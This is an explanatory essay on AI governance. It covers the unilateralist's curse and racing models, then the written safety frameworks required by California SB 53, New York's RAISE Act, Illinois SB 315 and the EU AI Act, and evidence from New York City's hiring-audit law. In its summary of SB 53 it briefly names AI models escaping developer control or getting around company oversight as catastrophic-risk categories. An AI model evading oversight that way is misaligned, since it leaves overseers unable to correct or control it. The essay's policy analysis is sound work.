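# Mandatory AI policies, training and accountability rules, and the consequences for developers who act alone

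## What is unilateral action, and why might rules be needed to prevent it?

Unilateral deployment means releasing or running a risky AI system on one actor's judgement, without the consent of the people it could harm or any check by them. It includes internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that built it. The people a dangerous model would harm usually have no say in whether a company runs it, and this is part of the case for rules. Governments have begun to require companies that build advanced AI models to write and follow safety policies, train staff, report incidents and answer for breaches.

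A company can act unilaterally by releasing a model that its peers have judged too dangerous or that a regulator has warned against. A team can do so by skipping its company's approval process, for instance by giving customers a "test version" before the safety review has finished. A single employee with access to a live system can do so by rewriting the instructions that steer a public chatbot or by switching off a filter. At least one AI company has blamed its chatbot's behaviour on a change like this.

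A company's own safety policy can restrain employees and teams, because management presumably wants them to obey it. It does much less to restrain managers who have already decided to go ahead, since they can amend the policy or interpret it in their own favor, so stopping the company takes someone outside it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Unilateral action can go wrong even when everyone involved means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can alone take a step that affects everybody, and each acts on her own estimate of whether it would do good. They show that such a group will take harmful steps too often. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could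 have imported rabbits and hadn't, but it took only one person who thought it was a good idea for the rabbits to be introduced.

The model is short. Suppose N agents consider the same initiative, which has a true value V\* that none of them can observe. Each agent sees V\* plus a random error d of her own, and acts if the total looks positive. If V\* is negative, an agent acts wrongly whenever her error is larger than −V\*. That happens with probability p = 1 − F(−V\*), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors. If the errors are independent, all N agents hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one acts is

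P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Each agent in this model is unbiased, as likely to underrate the initiative as to overrate it. But an agent who underrates it and holds back has no effect once another agent acts, so whether it goes ahead depends on the most optimistic estimate in the group. That estimate is less accurate in larger groups. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem, in which the average judgement of a group of reasonably competent people improves as the group grows.

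Suppose five AI developers could each release a system that would do harm, and each has an illustrative 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With twenty developers, it is about 88%. If each developer needs a second approver, who has the same error rate and errs independently, the chance that any one developer wrongly releases it drops to 1%, and the chance that at least one of the five does drops to about 5%.

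| Who judges a harmful system | At least one of 5 releases | At least one of 20 releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One judge per developer, all errors independent | 41% | 88% |
| Two judges per developer, all errors independent | 5% | 18% |
| Two judges, the second missing half of the first one's mistakes | 23% | 64% |
| Two judges, the second always agreeing with the first | 41% | 88% |
| One judge per developer, all developers making the same mistake | 10% | 10% |

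The same formula applies inside a company, where N is the number of people who can change the live system. If 200 engineers have that access and each has a 0.1% chance of making a harmful change in good faith in a given year, the chance of at least one such change that year is about 18%.

These figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors are probably correlated. If all five developers rely on the same flawed test, the chance that anyone releases the system falls from 41% to 10%, but in that 10% of cases all five release it. Correlation between the two approvers in one company makes the second approver less useful. Someone who reads the same test report, answers to the same boss and wants the same launch date may add very little. Correlated errors also make voting less reliable. A majority of five independent judges would wrongly pass the system less than 1% of the time, but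 five judges who share one error would pass it 10% of the time.

In the model, the initiative is also equally good or bad no matter who undertakes it. That assumption suits the rabbit example better than it suits AI, because a careful company and a careless one might release systems of similar ability with quite different safeguards.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to prevent mistaken unilateral action. Agents can pool their data and reasoning before anyone acts, though this is sometimes impractical and often leaves them in disagreement. Each agent can instead discount her own estimate by asking what the initiative would be worth if she were the most optimistic person in the group. In their worked case, where true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, a lone agent should act on any estimate above 0, while each of two agents should wait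 for an estimate of 0.54, and each of four should wait for 1. Finally, agents can keep their own views but leave the decision to a law, an institution or a vote. American microbiologists did roughly this in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. They kept to the agreement until the Asilomar conference the following February.

Mandatory rules make that last option compulsory. An obvious gap, noted in the paper, is that national laws can recreate the problem between countries, since the country that rates the initiative most highly is the most likely to allow it. It is also unclear who should vote. If three actors could go ahead and two want to, a vote among the three would approve the initiative, even if almost all of the millions of people affected would oppose it.

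### Misjudgement and racing

The unilateralist's curse concerns honest mistakes, but a developer in a race may knowingly take a risk because a rival would otherwise get there first.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

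When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety (s) by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, where e is enmity. With n teams, the cut also adds ε/n to the risk of disaster, from cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en) whenever µ is less than en. With µ and e both equal to 1, this probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five, even though no team in the model has misjudged anything. Halving the enmity lowers the five-team figure to 60%.

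People who work at AI companies report this kind of pressure. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (those training the most capable general models) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Two months later, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a commercially driven race to the bottom can make AI's risks more acute. These people are well placed to know, though they also have interests of their own. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race but notes that Anthropic is currently winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should police itself at all. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI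 development*, quotes Amodei himself as saying that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

People do confuse the unilateralist's curse with racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "unilateralist's curse" for a situation in which a developer thinks it is safer than its rival, so it moves sooner when it expects a catastrophe to be worse. This is mostly a racing mechanism, although it could start with a developer wrongly believing it is the safer one. An earlier research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), distinguishes the two problems more clearly. It sorts dangerous deployments partly by whether the developers knew about or intended the danger, and has a separate class for deployments that no single team was responsible for.

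A rule that prevents honest mistakes may not prevent racing, and vice versa. Better information helps a developer who has made an honest mistake, as does a colleague who might catch it. A developer who is racing already has the information, and a second approver in the same company feels the same competitive pressure. Preventing racing requires limits that also bind rivals, or penalties large enough to cancel the advantage of going first. Penalties can also reduce honest mistakes, depending on what triggers them. A developer who sincerely believes its model is safe will discount a fine for causing harm, because it doesn't expect to cause any, but it can't discount a fine for skipping the review in the same way.

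Sharing information can reduce or increase the danger, depending on what developers share. Pooling what they know about a hazard reduces the unilateralist's curse. In the racing model, however, the danger is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, and it increases when teams learn about capabilities. On these models, a rule requiring companies to disclose safety findings would therefore be easier to defend than one requiring them to disclose how close they are to the next breakthrough.

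### When acting alone is right

One objection to deferring to the consensus is that people who ignored it have often turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most others with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, adds Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, among others, and argues that loyalty, conformity and the punishment of dissenters already hold people back enough. It favors arguments about specific harms over a general case for deference.

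Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider vote, including the outsiders affected by the secret, might have backed Ellsberg. They also concede that if other pressures already suppress independent action too strongly, the curse may on balance have done good by counteracting them.

This objection seems strong against a general habit of deference but fairly weak against a rule about releasing dangerous AI systems. Ellsberg disclosed information about what his government was doing. A law can forbid an employee from deploying a model on her own and still protect her if she reports that the company is about to deploy a bad one.

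The concern about innovation is harder to dismiss, because checks also stop good projects. Suppose each approver wrongly rejects a safe system 10% of the time. Requiring two independent approvals raises a company's rate of wrong refusals from 10% to 19%. Giving each of five developers a veto over a beneficial release would reverse the unilateralist's curse, with a 41% chance that at least one would wrongly block it.

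In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016), who also worked on the racing model, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often manage the problem without anyone having to reason carefully about it. His example is a researcher whose computer screening turns up a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. She should almost certainly pass it on, even though she may be the one over-optimistic researcher among many, because drug development has many later stages designed to catch side effects. Similarly, most entrepreneurs' ideas fail, but society gains from their trying.

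So the first decision needs the most care where no later step will correct a mistake. Armstrong lists three such areas: small chances of extreme harm, activities that governments regulate badly, and new technologies. He gave future AI as an example of all three. Regulation of AI has begun to change since he wrote, and whether it has changed enough depends on what the new rules do.

### What kind of rule

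The rules rely on four main tools, and the arithmetic above gives a rough idea of what each could contribute. Written policies can specify who must approve a release and on what evidence, which may add a second judge. Training is meant to lower each judge's error rate. Named accountability makes an identified person answerable for a defined decision and lets a regulator sanction that person, which gives someone inside the company a reason to refuse. Penalties reduce what a company can expect to gain by going ahead, by an amount that depends on their size and the chance of getting caught. On the illustrative numbers, training that halved every developer's error rate would bring the 41% down to 23%, but it would have to cut error rates tenfold to match the effect of one truly independent approver.

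Regulators also have to choose which stage of an organisation's work a rule applies to. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide that work into planning, acting and output. Technology-based rules apply to the acting stage and prescribe equipment or steps. Performance-based rules apply to outputs and prescribe results. Management-based regulation applies to planning. It requires a firm to write and follow its own plan for a public goal, covering matters such as hazards, precautions, monitoring and staff training, but lets the firm choose the methods.

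American meat and poultry plants work under a rule of this kind. Each plant must map its production process, find the points where it can control contamination, set a limit for each point, check those limits on a schedule and record what it does when a limit is not met. The government requires the limits but largely lets the plant choose them. Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits industries where firms differ widely and inspectors have trouble measuring the results that matter.

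In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI is such an industry. A regulator can reasonably require an AI-assisted car brake to pass the ordinary test for brakes, but there is no equivalent test for a general-purpose model, because its uses are too varied and change too quickly, and its developer knows far more about it than the regulator does. Coglianese and Crum accept that management-based rules are "never guaranteed" to produce good results.

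The difficulty with unilateral deployment is that the firm writes its own plan. A developer that honestly overrates the safety of its model is likely to build the same misjudgement into its limits and tests, and then follow them faithfully. Meat plants don't need government approval of their plans in advance, although inspectors can later find the plans inadequate. If an AI rule works the same way, it may restrain a team or an employee while leaving the company as the only judge of whether to release its model. Coglianese and Crum do allow for stronger versions that would add a judge outside the company, through audits and, for riskier systems, a regulator who must approve the plan.

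## What do the laws require AI companies to write down and follow?

California, New York and Illinois use management-based regulation for the most capable AI models. Each state requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but does not make them wait for official approval. The European Union regulates many of the same companies and specifies in more detail what their frameworks should contain.

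California legislated first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, about a year after he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that he then described the new law as a blueprint for other states.

### Who California's law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material changes. 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days to perform 10^26 operations.

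Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller frontier developer has to publish some basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need a framework. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and few paying customers could therefore train a model as large as anyone's and still have to tell the public very little about its dangers.

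SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

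A model that helped cause several separate incidents with 40 casualties each would stay below the threshold, as would one that slightly harmed millions of people. But the definition covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from releasing it, so it includes dangerous models that a company does not release.

### What the framework must contain

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten matters that a large developer's framework must describe. For example, the developer must set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and explain how it finds out whether a model has reached them. It must also explain what precautions it takes in response, and how it reviews the test results and precautions when deciding whether to release the model or use it extensively inside the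 company.

For biological weapons, for instance, a developer might set a threshold at the point where its model can guide someone through the hard steps of making a pathogen. It might have biologists grade the model's answers to test for this. If the model reaches the threshold, the framework might require filters on biological questions, an attempt by outside experts to get past the filters, and a committee review of the results before anyone sets a release date. SB 53 requires a description of thresholds, precautions and a review, but it leaves these choices to the developer and doesn't set the level of any threshold or a standard for adequate precautions.

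The framework must also cover the company's use of outside evaluators, its response to critical safety incidents and its approach to national and international standards. It must explain how the company manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure these processes happen and how the company will revise the framework.

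SB 53 doesn't specify who makes the release decision. One company could give a safety officer a veto, another could send the decision to a board committee, and a third could let its chief executive decide alone after reading a memo. All three could comply, although they would probably differ widely in how often they released something harmful. An independent second approver would reduce the unilateralist's curse, but SB 53 doesn't require one, and describing a decision process doesn't reduce the curse by itself.

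The law provides a little more protection against an employee acting alone. One of the ten matters is how the company secures "unreleased model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. But an employee can change how a public chatbot behaves by editing its written instructions, without touching the weights, and the chatbot's model has already been released. A company could cover such edits only under its internal governance practices, and SB 53 doesn't require those practices to cover them.

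### Reports on releases and internal use

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every developer's report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, along with the company's website and a way to contact it. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. Developers can include this information in the system card, a technical document that many already publish with a model.

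Since the report can come out at the same time as the model, outsiders may have no time to read it and object before the release. A large developer could also report truthfully that no outside evaluator took part. But the report does create a record, so anyone can compare it with the company's framework and see whether it omits a test the framework promised.

The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but excludes access given primarily for developing or evaluating the model. A team that offers customers a "test version" before the safety review has finished might argue that the customers are evaluating it. That argument looks weak if thousands of them are using it for their ordinary work, but the law sets no limit on the number of testers or the length of a test. The Illinois General Assembly's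 *Public Act 104-0538* widens the exclusion slightly by adding "researching" to the permitted purposes.

Developers don't have to publish a report on internal deployment, but a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and tells the office about. They are confidential. They may be the only way for a public authority to learn that a company is running a dangerous unreleased model, but the office sees the company's summary of its own assessment, possibly months after the use began.

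### The incentive to write a vague framework

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that does not follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

This rule turns a company's promise into a legal duty. The major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, as stated in SB 53's findings, but a company that broke one mainly risked its reputation. The rule also gives management a reason to control staff, because a team that skips a review promised in the framework can put the whole company in breach.

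Unfortunately, it also makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. Suppose developers A and B each have a model that scores 30% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. A's framework promises not to release any model that scores above 20% until an outside evaluator has confirmed that the safeguards work. B's framework promises to "take appropriate evaluations into account". Both companies release their models without consulting an evaluator. A made the more useful promise but has plainly broken its framework, while B can reply that it took the score into account and decided to go ahead.

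Even a company that intends to keep its promises has some reason to make fewer of them. For illustration, if a framework contains 20 specific commitments, and the company has an independent 5% chance of accidentally missing each one in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With five commitments, it is about 23%. A cautious lawyer would probably suggest deleting some commitments or qualifying them with "where appropriate".

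A framework can also be precise but demand little. For example, a company could promise that its chief executive will read the test results before every release. That promise is easy to keep and check, but it doesn't restrain a chief executive who has already decided to release.

It is unclear how strongly all this affects companies. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so the fine alone gives a company little reason to rewrite its policy. The prospect of a public lawsuit may matter more. The incentive is inferred from the statute's wording, and showing whether companies are responding to it would require comparing successive frameworks.

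Several parts of SB 53, however, discourage developers from writing too little. A large developer can incur a penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document", so a framework that left out one of the ten matters would be a violation. A framework that covered all ten only in general terms is a harder case, because the text requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each matter, and a general statement of approach is arguably still a description. A court might demand more, particularly since the legislature's findings call for standardized and objective reporting, but the operative text doesn't define a minimum level of detail.

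SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, and large developers may not mislead the public about whether they are following their frameworks. This makes it harder for companies to use impressive language to conceal that they are doing nothing. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believes its model is safe, on evidence that no careful person would accept, could therefore still be liable for telling the public so. The rule applies to what the company says about the model, so the company can still release the model and say less.

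A large developer must also review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that replaced "we will not release" with "we will consider whether to release" would have to publicly justify the change. But nothing in the text seems to stop a company from amending its framework, releasing a model under the amended version the next day and publishing its reasons four weeks later. It would still have to publish a transparency report on the day of release, and if that report described compliance with a framework nobody else had seen, the rule against misleading statements might apply.

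The law also lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, so far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Some redaction is sensible, since precise details of how a company detects attempts to build weapons could help someone evade detection. But redaction may also make the public version of a detailed framework look much like a vague one.

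### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed considerably before reaching its present form. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes, and she signed the amendment containing those changes in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

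According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the earlier bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself had determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The amended law has no such ban.

How much New York lost by dropping the ban depends on why developers release dangerous models. The ban applied only if a developer determined that its own model was dangerous, so it would have done nothing about a developer that wrongly believed its model was safe. It could have helped against a developer that knew the risk but released the model anyway because it was racing competitors. But it would also have given that developer a reason to avoid reaching a clear conclusion in writing.

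The current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is close to California's law, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, the same ten matters and the same rule on breaking one's own framework. The differences are mostly small ones of wording and supervision, but some affect how vague a framework can be. California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each matter, while New York's requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. A framework made of generalities would be easier to challenge under New York's wording. A company that operates in both states will probably write one framework for both, so New York's requirement could also give Californians a more detailed framework to read.

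New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to carry out the law. The office can make rules and can consider requiring developers to publish more information or send it their frameworks. It could respond to vague frameworks without waiting for new legislation, although the law doesn't expressly let it reject a framework as too weak. A developer that wants a schedule other than every three months for its internal-use summaries needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to choose a reasonable schedule and tell the state. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology reviews the California law's definitions each year and can recommend changes.

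Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one regulatory template. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists much the same documents as the other states require, including a framework updated annually, transparency reports before deployment and summaries of risk assessments. Companies send the summaries that cover internal use to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

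The main addition in the Illinois Act is a compulsory outside audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, point out that neither California nor New York requires large developers to hire an independent third party to check their compliance every year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028.

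An audit should make it harder for a company to ignore its framework. It may do less to fix a weak framework, since an auditor who checks whether a company "took appropriate evaluations into account" will nearly always find that it did. Audits might even give companies more reason to write vague commitments, because an auditor can more easily show that a company has broken a precise one.

### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

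The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required companies that provide general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation about how they trained and tested each model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a developer has used more than 10^25 operations to train a model, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. These duties apply when a provider places a model on the EU market, with no $500 million revenue condition.

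The Articles are brief, and most of the detail comes from a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, whose Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to write a framework and send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company also agrees to send the office a report on each model, normally by the time of release.

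The Code allows much less vagueness than SB 53. Signatories agree to define measurable tiers of risk that refer to the model's capabilities, and to explain how they decide whether the risk at each tier is acceptable. They also agree to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. A company that wrote "We will take appropriate evaluations into account" would not meet the requirement for measurable tiers. The company still decides what risk is acceptable, so an over-optimistic developer could set its tiers too high, but a regulator could see where it had set them.

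Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, keeps this arrangement. Under the regulation, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company has complied with the law, but providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The Commission must publish its assessment, and it can no longer approve the code through a formal implementing act.

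The same regulation also lets the AI Office make commitments binding when a company offers them to put things right during an investigation. This power covers AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company has built on its own general-purpose model. The office must reject commitments that are too weak to ensure compliance. No official in California has an equivalent power over a framework. However, this bargaining begins only after the office has reason to suspect a violation.

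| Law | What triggers it | Main documents | Regulator | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; framework required above $500 million in revenue | Framework, release report, internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services receives summaries; Attorney General sues | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same three documents, plus a disclosure statement | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues | 1 January 2027 |
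| Illinois SB 315 | Closely similar thresholds | Same three documents, plus an annual outside audit | Emergency management agency receives summaries; Attorney General sues | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market; heavier duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation; framework and model report for Code signatories | AI Office of the European Commission | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

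### Can a regulator stop a release in advance?

None of the laws in the table lets a regulator block the release of a frontier model because it considers the model too dangerous. A developer that has published its documents can release the model without anyone's permission.

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives information and the Attorney General can seek a penalty after a violation. SB 53 gives neither office grounds to object to a release, even one it considers reckless, if the company has followed its framework and described the risks honestly. Illinois adds a yearly audit, but its timing is not tied to the release of any particular model.

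From 2027, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid its share of the new office's costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people, and a company that fails to file one risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. This is a registration system, although it resembles licensing, since the New York State Senate text has no provision for refusing a statement because a model is unsafe. A later legislature could add safety conditions to it more easily than it could build a licensing system from nothing.

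The European Commission has stronger powers, which it would mostly use after a release. It can evaluate a general-purpose model, ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine providers that refuse. Early documents could help it act quickly, but companies don't have to wait for the Commission's answer before releasing a model, and a recall may achieve little if a company has let the public download the model's weights.

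The EU does require advance approval for some AI systems with specific uses. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office is responsible for testing certain high-risk systems before they reach the market if the AI Act requires an outside body to assess them, and it must delegate the testing to approved assessment organisations. This covers systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. The European Union notes that, among the high-risk uses the Act lists separately from regulated products, only biometric systems currently need outside assessment. So a company might need approval for a facial-recognition system built on its model, but not for the model itself.

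### Organisations that build or use high-risk AI

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to many more organisations than its rules on frontier models. They cover AI used in areas such as hiring, credit decisions, education and policing, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The danger is usually to a particular applicant, patient or suspect, and the organisation acting alone may be a bank or a hospital.

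Article 17 requires the company that provides a high-risk AI system to run a quality-management system, set out in written policies, procedures and instructions. These must cover the AI system's design and testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after release, record-keeping, communication with the authorities, and the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Unlike an American safety framework, these documents support separate legal requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity, and a vague policy wouldn't excuse a system that failed to meet them. For most uses outside regulated products, though, the provider assesses its own compliance.

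Article 26 covers deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a system in their work. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the system performs and keep its logs for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. A hospital that sees a diagnostic system failing therefore has to decide for itself whether to suspend use, even if the manufacturer believes the system works.

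The amending regulation moved these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products, because the technical standards were late and many national authorities weren't ready. Providers must scale their quality management to the size of their organisation without lowering the level of protection, and many small and medium-sized companies will be able to meet parts of Article 17 in a simplified way.

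As an awkward side effect, the delay gives a company with a nearly finished high-risk system a reason to release it in November 2027 instead of January 2028. If the company lawfully puts the system on the market before the relevant date, the new duties apply only once it significantly changes the design. Putting one unit on the market is enough, and the company can then keep selling units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

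In the United States, federal agencies have followed M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It gave them a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the system, and provide for human oversight and appeals. The assessment must include a review by someone in the agency who didn't work on developing the system, so the memorandum requires independent review more directly than SB 53 does. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't meet the minimum practices unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. The memorandum doesn't directly regulate the companies that sell to agencies.

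Colorado tried to apply similar duties to private businesses. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts SB 53's focus on frontier developers with Colorado's approach, which covered both developing and using high-risk systems. Colorado's 2024 law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and it required deployers to have a risk-management policy and complete impact assessments. Deployers that followed a recognised risk-management framework would have had a defence in some cases, which would have given them a reason to write more thorough policies. But the legislature postponed the law from February to 30 June 2026, amid pressure from businesses and the governor to narrow it, so the 2024 text may no longer reflect what Colorado requires.

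## Do compulsory written policies change conduct?

Most of these laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. One exception is New York City's Local Law 144, which has regulated AI in hiring since July 2023. Researchers have counted how many employers publish what it requires, and state auditors have examined how the city enforces it, but nobody yet knows whether it has made hiring fairer. Better evidence on results comes from factories, workplaces and hospitals, where governments have required written plans for much longer.

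### New York City's law on hiring tools

Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people, such as software that scores applicants. Every year, the employer must have an independent auditor compare how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes, and must post the results on its website. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation.

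Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for these documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students checked 391 employers in autumn 2023 and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

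The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants. But the researchers drew their sample from a list that included some employers they already knew had posted audits, which would tend to raise the rate.

The 95% may include employers that didn't have to comply with the law. An employer has to comply only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other factors, including human judgement. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only one of them would need an audit. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that employers can properly treat themselves as exempt if human managers play the predominant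 role in decisions. Employers make this judgement themselves, and outsiders can't see how they weigh a score.

Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when an outsider finds no audit. The employer may have no tool that requires an audit, may have decided that the law doesn't apply to it, may have posted the audit somewhere obscure, or may be hiding it. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers wrote to them, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

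The audits that employers did publish showed few signs of discrimination. American regulators often use a rule of thumb that a selection rate below 80% of the most-selected group's rate suggests discrimination. If a tool passes 50 out of 100 men and 35 out of 100 women, for example, the ratio is 0.7, below the threshold. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Most of the tools may have been fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market would fail this test, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it.

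Employers have a reason to withhold bad audits. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a bad result can lawfully keep using the tool, but publishing the result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers are withholding bad audits, but their data are what we would expect if employers were.

The audits may also vary in quality. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools from software companies, so they and their auditors often can't examine the underlying system.

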